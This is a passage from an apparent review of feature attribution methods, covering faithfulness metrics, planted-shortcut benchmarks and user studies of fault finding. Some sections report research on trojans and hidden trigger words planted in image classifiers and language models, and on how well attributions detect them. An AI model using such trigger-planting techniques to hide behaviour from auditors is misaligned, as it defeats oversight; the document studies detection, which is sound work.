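They then ask what could justify choosing one metric. They name explanatory considerations (what the explanation is about), institutional ones (the rules it must follow) and normative ones (the purposes it serves). They apply these to the notices in which US lenders must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed grouping features into factors, calculating each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved applicant, and naming the factors with the largest values.

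All three kinds of consideration support comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. The notice explains why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it, one of the official example methods uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the notice is meant to show people where they fell short. The bank's procedure allows this comparison, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile.

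The same considerations don't settle how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score but add nothing separately, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice listing the two largest factors would name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

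Measuring the effect of correcting one factor isn't always better. If two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one changes nothing, so both get zero, just as occlusion gives zero to the main signs in the fraud model. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open. Their framework can help identify a decision that needs a reason, but there may be no good reason for it.

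### Fixing the question first

On the different-questions view, we should expect the metrics to conflict, and we should choose the metric that matches the question. Someone who wants to know what happens when a feature of the linear model drops to zero should test by setting features to zero, and gradient times input is the better method for that question. The gradient is better for someone interested in small measurement errors, who should test by adding noise.

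Critics can reply that this makes the test circular. An analyst who prefers gradient times input can choose zeros and present the resulting win as validation. The bank's notices are an even clearer case. Shanklin and colleagues prove that a notice naming the factors with the largest Shapley values always gets the best score on a faithfulness metric that compares the same two applicants and uses Shapley weights. Because this holds for any model, the score would be no evidence that the notices gave the applicant the right reasons.

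A faithfulness test is no longer circular if someone fixes the question, the way features are removed, the number of features to alter and the rule for combining the results before seeing any scores. The results can then go against the analyst's preferred method. The test still can't show that the question was the right one, but people can debate that separately, without knowing which method will benefit.

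Once the question is that precise, though, the analyst may not need a metric. If the question is how much the output falls when one feature is set to zero, occlusion gives the answer, and an infidelity test that removes one feature at a time only repeats the calculation. Metrics are more useful when the exact answer would take too long to compute, as with Shapley values for a model with hundreds of features. An analyst can then compare two estimates by how well they predict the output on new random sets of removed features, weighted to match the Shapley formula. Both are estimates of the same quantity, so if one does clearly worse, it contains more error, and a difference in question can't explain the gap.

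## Tests on models whose workings are known

Faithfulness metrics are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows in advance which features a trained model relies on. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a feature, such as a watermark, and making the model depend on it:

1. Train or build a model that has to use the planted feature.
2. Confirm that it does, for example by adding the feature to new inputs and checking that the predictions follow it.
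3. Compute attributions and see how high they rank the feature.

Sarpong and Commey point out that planting a feature gives researchers a known answer about what the model relies on, which they can't get from the words that human readers mark as evidence. A computer can score an attribution against that answer, although people who see the same attribution may still miss the fault in the model.

### Making sure the model uses the feature

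Planting a feature isn't enough, because the model may ignore it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) criticises an early benchmark, introduced in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), for this reason. Attributions were supposed to highlight an object that predicted the label, but the background predicted the label too, so a model could do well without using the object.

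Zhou and colleagues solved this by giving random labels to photographs of two similar bird species. They then altered only the images with one of the labels, for example by blurring the edges, darkening the centre or adding a watermark. The birds no longer predicted the labels, so a network could do better than chance only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 classified more than 95% of the test images correctly.

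In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, one new word determined the label. In another, that word counted only if a second new word was present, and in a third, the order of two new words determined the label. Networks trained with these shortcuts classified at least 99.7% of the test texts correctly, while networks trained on the original data got 50%. Results were very similar when the shortcut contradicted the rest of the text, so the networks weren't simply classifying the texts by their original content.

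### Finding a watermark, and finding its absence

SHAP did best of the five methods that Zhou and colleagues tested on images. On average, it put 69% of its attribution on the altered area. Random scores would have put about 40% there, since the area covered 40% of the image. No method was consistently close to 100%.

A target of 100% is probably too strict. The networks' accuracy shows that the alteration decides the class, but the bird can still raise or lower the class score without changing the class. Some attribution outside the altered area may therefore be correct.

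The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, though a network can use either. Suppose a network assigns a photograph to the second class because the photograph has no watermark. LIME hides parts of the image, but hiding an empty corner doesn't add a watermark, so the corner gets a low score. That score correctly describes the effect of hiding the corner. To learn why the network chose the second class, the user needs a baseline that includes watermarked images. SHAP used the whole test set as its baseline, which may be one reason it did best.

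Zhou and colleagues found a clearer failure with attention weights. A network uses these weights to combine the words of a text, and some researchers treat them as attributions. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. This network reads the text in both directions before applying attention, so information about an article may already have spread to the words around it. The weights may describe the attention step accurately, but they don't show which words the prediction depended on.

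### No method found every shortcut

Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of a method's top-ranked words that belonged to the shortcut. They checked the top word for one-word shortcuts and the top two for the others. The table shows the results on short film reviews for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, and for BERT, a transformer.

| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
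|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The gradient was the best method for BERT but found only about half of the two-word shortcuts in the LSTM. Gradient times input found every one-word shortcut in the LSTM, but it did badly on BERT, and its precision was 0.35 when the shortcut was a word in context in longer reviews. A developer who tested gradient times input only on the LSTM with one planted word would have seen neither problem.

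Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. In these networks, the gradient for a word is a list of numbers, and the table scores the word by the length of that list, treated as a vector. When Bastings and colleagues used the average of the numbers instead, precision on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. The average measures how the output responds if all the numbers that represent the word rise equally, but a developer looking for shortcuts has no reason to ask about that.

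The precision figures come from a single training run for each network, so small differences between methods may not be reliable. The gap between 1.00 and 0.31 on BERT's ordered pairs is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

### Contributions and importance

Koenen and Wright simulated tabular data in which each feature made a separate, known contribution to the outcome. They trained 200 networks for each setting and measured the correlation between each feature's attributions and its true contributions across 1,000 test cases. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and fast approximations of Shapley values did well, but the gradient's correlations were mostly around zero, as we would expect of a method that measures sensitivity rather than contributions.

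In a second simulation, only 10 of the 20 features affected the outcome, and each method had to rank those 10 first. The gradient did this almost perfectly for linear effects, while Integrated Gradients with the average input as its baseline had clear weaknesses. If an important feature has its average value in a particular case, its contribution relative to the average is zero, so Integrated Gradients can correctly rank it below a feature that hardly matters overall.

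The approximations of Shapley values did well in both simulations, particularly a version of DeepLIFT that averages over many baselines. This is good evidence for using them when features act separately, but the simulations included no interactions or correlated features, which cause most of the disputes about Shapley values.

### Models built by hand

A trained network may not have learned exactly the rule its developers intended. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by setting the weights of small networks by hand, so that each follows a known rule. The table gives the mean squared difference between each method's scores and the benchmark's answer for four of these rules.

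| Method | Weighted sum | Interacting features | Cancelling features | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.175 | 3.287 |
| Shapley sampling | 0 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |

Some of these differences are probably errors. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so KernelSHAP's much larger error on OR is hard to explain as the answer to a different question.

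The benchmark also exposed a software fault. In one model, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these features zero, but the version in Captum, a popular software library, gave them large scores, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place. Correcting the step reduced the error to zero. This strongly supports the hidden-error view, because no choice of baseline or neighbourhood would make the original scores correct.

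Other differences come from the benchmark's own definition of the right answer. Suppose a feature x has a weight of 1 when a switch is off and 3 when it is on. With x = 2 and the switch on, the output is 6. Turning the switch off lowers it to 2, and setting x to zero lowers it to 0. The benchmark's test for interacting features sets x to zero first and then turns off the switch. Its test for cancelling features removes the equivalent of the switch first. Shapley values average the two orders:

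| Rule | Score for x | Score for the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Remove x first | 6 | 0 |
| Remove the switch first | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 2 |

Exact Shapley values therefore count as wrong in the interaction test. For OR, the benchmark divides the credit equally among the inputs that are true. By that rule, the first two warning signs in the fraud model should each get 0.5. Occlusion correctly gives each a score of 0, because removing either one alone changes nothing, but the benchmark would count this as an error. Researchers who know every weight in a model know what it does, but they still have to choose what the scores should measure.

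Results on hand-built networks may also not apply to trained ones. Gradient times input had an error of 3.287 on the hand-built OR network but only 0.066 on a trained network that followed the same rule almost perfectly. *AttributionLab* (2023) also uses a fully synthetic setting and presents such tests as a controlled laboratory for examining methods before deployment.

### Trigger words in language models

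Lee and colleagues also trained a small version of the language model Llama to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They scored how much of each method's attribution fell on that word. Removing one word at a time scored 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04.

Training the model heavily enough to respond so reliably cut its accuracy on a set of maths problems from about 50% to 8%. No method scored above 0.08 on a version that kept the original accuracy, so the methods did best on the model least like one people would use.

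In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) planted triggers in language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. A rule in the question told the model to treat a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained code words such as "velvet". Without the rule, the model put the probability of an emergency below 2%.

In some cases, any one of two or three code words was enough to trigger the model. Delaunay points out that removing one word at a time misses this redundancy, just as occlusion gave a score of zero to the first two warning signs in the fraud model. A developer looking for every hidden trigger needs a different method.

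The results also depend on whether the method explains a model's probabilities or its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Delaunay gives an example in which deleting one of two redundant clues lowers a probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The log-odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8, which is much easier to notice. For rules where any one code word was enough, KernelSHAP recovered 89 to 100% of the interactions between pairs of words when it explained log-odds, but 57 to 82% when it explained probabilities.

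Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied features inside a language model instead of words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into more interpretable parts, and compared pairs of texts that differed by a known edit. Attributions had an AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) of 0.79 when the edit inserted sentiment but only 0.52 when it deleted sentiment, so the methods had difficulty showing the effect of something absent, as with the missing watermark.

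Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it on a real model, by training a similar model on a known shortcut and checking that the method finds it. Bastings and colleagues' results suggest that the planted shortcut should be the kind the developer suspects, and that the test model should be the same type of network as the real one. If either of two features could be enough for the real model to make its prediction, the test should include such a pair.

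### A highlighted feature that the model may not rely on

An attribution method can pass a planted-feature test for the wrong reason. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three sets of networks to tell cats from dogs. A watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set's training images, on half of each in the second's, and on none in the third's. The first set used the watermark as a clue, since its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark no longer predicted the class.

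Five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, highlighted the watermark in all three sets. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to the watermark's area, while whether the watermark had predicted the class during training explained at most 3%. If Clark and colleagues had tested only the first set, the methods would have appeared to detect the shortcut. A test that uses a planted feature therefore needs a control model that doesn't rely on that feature to predict the class.

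The highlighting was less clearly wrong in the control models. The networks trained without watermarks became slightly less accurate when watermarks appeared, so the watermark affected their output. The networks trained on balanced data may have used the watermark to work out what the picture underneath looked like. Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the scores, which might have separated evidence for "dog" from a correction for the watermark.

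### When a model needs an uninformative feature

A feature that says nothing about the target but helps a model interpret another feature is a suppressor variable. Suppose a doctor wants to detect a signal that is either 1 or −1. One instrument measures the signal plus noise, x₁, and another measures only the noise, x₂. The noise is also 1 or −1, independently of the signal:

| Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
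|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which always recovers the signal. Knowing only x₂ doesn't help, since it is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the signal is. Knowing only x₁ isn't enough to determine the signal when x₁ is 0.

In the second row, gradient times input, occlusion with a zero and Shapley values with marginal removal all give scores of (0, 1), assigning all the credit to the suppressor. Shapley values with conditional removal give (0.5, 0.5), because neither measurement reveals the signal without the other.

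Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, use an equivalent example to argue that popular methods fail at important tasks. They want a feature to count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. For instance, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that age is linked to the disease, or reject a good model for using age.

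They add that faithfulness metrics can't detect this problem. Replacing x₂ with zero makes the model less accurate, so methods that give x₂ credit score better on these metrics. In reality, however, a change in the noise would alter both measurements and leave the model's output unchanged.

A defender of these methods can reply that the scores describe the model correctly. In the second row, x₁ has its average value of 0, and changing x₂ from −1 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. An attribution that gave x₂ a score of zero would hide that the model depends on it. The defender is right about the model, but questions about the data are separate, as discussed earlier.

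Haufe and colleagues are right that these scores can't identify features associated with the disease. The weights 1 and −1 would be the same if x₁ and x₂ were independent causes of the outcome, so nobody can tell from the model alone that x₂ is a suppressor. Some methods use the training data to give suppressors a score of zero in simple linear examples, but they either don't apply to nonlinear models or do poorly on nonlinear tests. A hospital deciding whether to stop recording x₂ should know that the model depends on it, while a researcher looking for signs of the disease should ignore its high score.

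## Whether attributions help people find faults in models

A computer can check whether an attribution ranks a planted watermark first, but in practice a person has to look at the attribution, recognise the problem and act on it. If attributions answer real questions about a model, people who have them should find faults they would otherwise miss.

Studies of whether attributions help people find faults in models measure several kinds of success. Suppose a model detects arthritis in knee X-rays by reading a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. An engineer might notice that the heatmap looks odd, name the tag as the cause, or decide not to deploy the model. The engineer may also notice the odd heatmap but still approve the model, or reject the model for an unrelated reason without ever seeing the tag. A study that measures only one of these outcomes is therefore weak evidence about the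 other two.

### Noticing a fault without rejecting the model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw dog photographs, the model's predictions, and heatmaps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The table shows the median ratings for a sound model and two faulty ones.

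| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but mostly because of its wrong predictions, not the heatmaps. The same was true of a model whose top layer had random weights and of a model tested on breeds it had never learned.

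The model that relied on the background is a better test of the heatmaps. For each method, most participants said the heatmap didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model. They chose that reason from a list, which doesn't establish that they had identified the background as the cause. Because every participant saw heatmaps, the study can't show how many would have had doubts without them.

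### Known and unknown faults

In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), 200 participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it.

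Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps and others saw only predictions. The study also included two kinds of explanation that aren't feature attributions. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. Influence ranking lists the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
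|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both TCAV and a warning gave the spurious model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for users who didn't know about the signal. They are right that these users didn't reject the model, since a rating of 3 isn't a rejection. But without a warning, SmoothGrad users rated the spurious model a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The heatmaps seem to have raised some doubt.

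A warning about a suspect signal matters because a heatmap can highlight the signal only if the image contains it. Adebayo and colleagues recommend that people using attributions to confirm a suspicion choose inputs that contain the suspected signal and explain the class associated with it. They trained one model on hand X-rays in which a hospital's tag appeared only on images of children who hadn't reached puberty. An engineer who suspects that the model relies on the tag can use occlusion to measure how far the "pre-puberty" score falls when the tag is covered. Without that suspicion, the engineer may look only at X-rays without tags, or explain a different class.

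This limits the different-questions view, because matching the method to the question doesn't help someone who has no question yet. An attribution can sometimes suggest one. With the newsgroup classifier from Ribeiro and colleagues, people could notice the word "Posting" without suspecting it beforehand, because it was in the text and clearly had nothing to do with religion. A blurred background is harder to identify, because a heatmap may highlight the background without showing that the blur is what matters. In computer-scored tests, the attribution methods did badly on blur even when the researchers knew to look for it.

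Knowing about a signal can also lead to false alarms. Heatmaps often highlighted the tag even when the model didn't rely on it, as in the watermark tests by Clark and colleagues, so a user warned about the tag could reject a sound model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown signals after all, but it supports this with computed scores rather than people's judgements.

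### Finding planted trojans

A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular wrong answer when its input contains a trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 of them in an image classifier. For example, a smiley-face sticker made the classifier label a photograph "bullfrog" about 96% of the time, and a fork made it label a photograph "cicada" about 31% of the time.

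They tested nine versions of feature synthesis, which generates or assembles image features that push the network towards a chosen class. The user needs only a class to investigate, not an image that contains the trigger. Of the 1,000 participants, 100 saw the results of each method and another 100 saw the results of all nine. For each trojan, participants looked at the images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

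No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time overall. All the methods failed on triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as one that gave it the texture of jellybeans. People who saw the results of every method did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

These people never saw attributions. Casper and colleagues instead scored 16 attribution methods by computer, using images that contained the trigger, and only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. They conclude that feature synthesis achieves more with less information, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The score measured how closely each heatmap matched the trigger pixel by pixel, so a heatmap that covered only half of a smiley face could score poorly and still show a person what the trigger was.

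The case for feature synthesis is stronger when the fault is unknown, because attributions can't reveal a trigger that is absent from the user's images. But the participants had an easier task than investigating an unknown fault, since they didn't have to work out that a trigger existed and only had to recognise it in a list. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real faults may also be harder to find because planted trojans tend to create unusually strong associations.

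### Predicting what a model will do

Another way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict its output. This doesn't measure fault finding directly, but someone who learns that a model identifies wolves by the snow behind them should be able to predict its mistakes.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people for three tasks of this kind. Participants studied 15 images with the model's predictions, in three batches of five. After each batch, they predicted the model's output for seven new images without seeing any explanation. While studying, some groups also saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods, and a control group saw heatmaps computed from the image alone.

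In the first task, the model used the background to tell huskies from wolves. In the second, a model sorted leaves into two plant families that participants were unlikely to tell apart by shape. In the third, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives accuracy relative to that of people who saw no heatmaps, which is set to 1. Bold marks a statistically significant improvement.

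| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

On the husky task, participants had to work out the model's rule for themselves. After the last batch, those who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 84% of the outputs correctly, while those who had seen no heatmaps predicted 63%. This is the best evidence here that attributions can help people with a fault nobody has told them about, at least when the cue is large and visible in the images. The study didn't ask participants to name the fault or to decide whether to use the model.

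No method helped people with the task of telling two fox species apart. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not what it is about those parts that matters. If the network uses the shape of the ears, highlighting the ears of both species doesn't reveal which shape goes with which label. They found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, although this pattern comes from only three tasks. Scores on the deletion metric didn't predict which methods would help people.

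The best method also changed with the task. The gradient was among the least useful for huskies and wolves but tied for first on leaves. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps may suit a large patch of snow better than the veins of a leaf. The change in ranking somewhat supports the advice to choose a method for the task, but the methods differed little on leaves.

### Seeing what the model chose, but not whether it was right

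*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies, each with 50 participants, covering Grad-CAM and three kinds of model designed to be interpretable. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and four Grad-CAM heatmaps, one for each of four species, with the species names hidden. They chose the species they thought was correct and the one they thought the model had predicted.

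When the model was right, participants found the correct species 71% of the time. When it was wrong, they found the correct species only 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing, but they identified the model's choice 54% of the time. The heatmaps therefore gave them some information about the model but did not help them correct it. This is reasonable, because an attribution describes the model's behaviour and contains no information about the right answer.

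When participants saw a single prediction with its heatmap, they accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues interpret this as evidence that explanations lead people to trust a model even when it is wrong. But the study had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so people may tend to accept a model's answers with or without them. Participants did value the explanations. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it was at least 6 percentage points more accurate than one with them for low-risk uses, and 11 points for high-risk uses.

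Attributions for tabular data can make a model easier to predict. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict a model's classifications of wine, forests or people's incomes from five features. Some saw signed LIME or SHAP scores, some saw the same scores with the negative ones set to zero, and the rest saw no scores. People who saw the signed scores did significantly better than those who saw none.

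They did so by adding up the scores for and against each class. SHAP scores satisfy completeness, so a user can often read the answer from the lengths of the bars without learning anything about the model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' more informative result is that people who had practised with the scores still generally did better after the scores were taken away than people who had never seen any. The comparison group was small, though. The planned assignment would have put only about 48 of the 335 people in it, or 16 per dataset.

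### Language models

Recent studies of language models mostly test explanations that the model writes itself, not attributions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, altered 50 yes/no questions in seven ways each. People predicted GPT-4's answers to the altered questions more accurately when they could read its explanation of the original answer. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries, but that explanations of medical suggestions had much more room for improvement.

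*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used language models in place of human users, with less encouraging results. Five models tried to predict the behaviour of two others, and ordinary explanations didn't help. The researchers then trained the two models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong and misled the stronger ones.

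These results don't show whether attributions would do better. *CafGa* (2025) did study attributions for language models, but it asked people which of three explanations was most helpful, and people can prefer an explanation that hides a fault. Casper and colleagues mention a more practical success, in which attributions guided searches for wording that makes a language model fail. In these searches, the researcher starts with a particular text and tests each change by running the model, so an unhelpful attribution wastes time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion.

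### Accurate information about the wrong thing

Extra information can also make a fault harder to notice. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people the profiles of eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group saw little else, another also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures, charts of the candidate's scores, and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was accurate, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

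People who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other groups. They also agreed with 89% of its errors, compared with 75%. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Only three people in the study partly identified what the model used, and nobody fully identified it, so many of those who noticed discrimination couldn't name the rule that caused it.

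Correll and colleagues' results show that correct information can make people more confident in a bad model if it answers a question unrelated to the fault. The study deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would probably have revealed the fault, so it isn't evidence that attributions mislead people. But an accurate attribution that doesn't fit the user's question might also make them more confident in a bad model.

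### Are these studies fair to attributions?

Defenders of attributions can argue that poor interfaces caused some of the failures. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding information that some of the models use. These complaints mainly concern models that compare parts of an image with stored examples, not Grad-CAM. But presentation clearly matters. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues removed the negative scores, some people treated the remaining scores as if they were the features themselves.

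Another objection is that the participants lacked training. Colin and colleagues recruited online workers, as did Kim and colleagues. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension test, so their results apply only to people who could already read the scores. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues partly answers the objection, because about half of its participants had trained a model. The participants in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) were 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, but they rated and compared heatmaps rather than looking for faults.

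Expertise in the subject may not be enough either. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites a randomised study in which explanations didn't offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions.

Some studies had too few participants to reliably detect a useful effect. If an attribution raises the share of people who can name a fault from 40% to 60%, a study needs about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Casper and colleagues had 100, but Kim and colleagues had 50. Colin and colleagues had about 30 for each method and task, so a null result from their study doesn't rule out a useful effect.

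Many of the image studies also used older networks, such as ResNet50. This matters less for the tabular study, whose model types, including boosted trees, are still common. The objection still applies to language models, because none of the studies above tested whether attributions help people find faults in language models.

If attribution methods answer different questions, the main objection to studies of whether they help people find faults is that researchers didn't choose the methods to suit the task. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes studies that let users suggest repairs and measure how much the model improves. That is a more practical outcome than a trust rating, but it doesn't test the choice of method. Colin and colleagues come closest to doing so by trying six methods on three tasks, but they found out which worked best only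 afterwards.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would state a question first, then randomly give people a method that answers it or one that answers a different question. The fraud model would work, because occlusion and Shapley values give opposite rankings that are both correct:

| Question | Matched method | Mismatched method |
|---|---|---|
| Which warning signs raised this score above that of a transaction with none? | Shapley values | Occlusion |
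| Which single sign, if removed, would lower the score most? | Occlusion | Shapley values |

Each method matches one question but not the other, so if people did better when the method matched the question, it couldn't be because one method is easier to read.

Each question also needs a fault for people to find. For the first, both main warning signs could record a customer's nationality, which the bank must not use. Occlusion would hide this problem by giving both signs an attribution of zero. For the second, the bank could promise customers that correcting a false warning sign will lower their score. Shapley values would seem to support that promise, but a customer who corrected only one of the main signs would keep the same score.

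Participants would describe any fault in their own words before deciding whether to approve the model, so that researchers could score noticing, naming and deciding separately. Some models would have no fault, so that researchers could measure false alarms. One comparison group would see only predictions, and another could change the inputs and run the model. Half of the participants in every group would receive the question, and the other half would only be told to check the model.

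On the different-questions view, people given a question should find more faults in a model when they use the method that matches the question than when they use a mismatched method or see only the model's predictions. The limited-information view would gain support if the matched method did no better than predictions alone, or if people did just as well by running the model. If matching helped only the people who were given the question, choosing the right method would help people investigate a fault they already suspect, but not find one that nobody suspects.

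## How practitioners choose between disagreeing attributions

Nobody has yet run that experiment, but interviews and surveys show how people choose between attributions now. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 88% almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 84% had seen methods disagree.

Twenty-one of the practitioners relied most on the set of top features, usually the top five to ten, and 19 also relied on the signs of the scores. Although 96% thought the raw scores weren't comparable, one complained that the explanations "should agree on what are the most important features". They don't have to agree on this, since the opposite rankings for the fraud model were both correct.

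When Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets, they used enough samples that adding more barely changed the scores, so sampling error explains little of the disagreement. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Pairs of methods gave the same rank to a smaller share of features in data on German loan applicants than in COMPAS, but the loan data have 20 features and COMPAS has 7. Two random rankings match in one position on average, which is 14% of 7 features but 5% of 20.

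### Choosing between two lists

The online study by Krishna and colleagues had 25 participants (24 according to the paper's introduction), 13 from universities and 12 from three companies. Each saw five pairs of attributions for COMPAS predictions and said which attribution in each pair they would rely on. The researchers didn't tell them what the explanation was for. For each pair of methods, the researchers picked the defendant for whom the two feature rankings agreed most, yet in 68% of responses participants said that the attributions mostly or completely disagreed.

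Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". They gave three main reasons for their choices:

- *The method is better in general (33%).* They cited its theory, its stability or a more recent paper.
- *The result fits intuition (32%).* They preferred the list whose scores looked right for the defendant.
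- *The data are tabular (23%).* They used LIME and SHAP for tables as a matter of habit.

Choosing by intuition is the riskiest of these, because a list that exposes a fault may look wrong. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might indicate bias in the data. Someone who expected prior convictions at the top could have discarded the same list. Choosing by data type is closer to what Han and colleagues advise, but their advice distinguishes continuous features from binary ones, and COMPAS has both.

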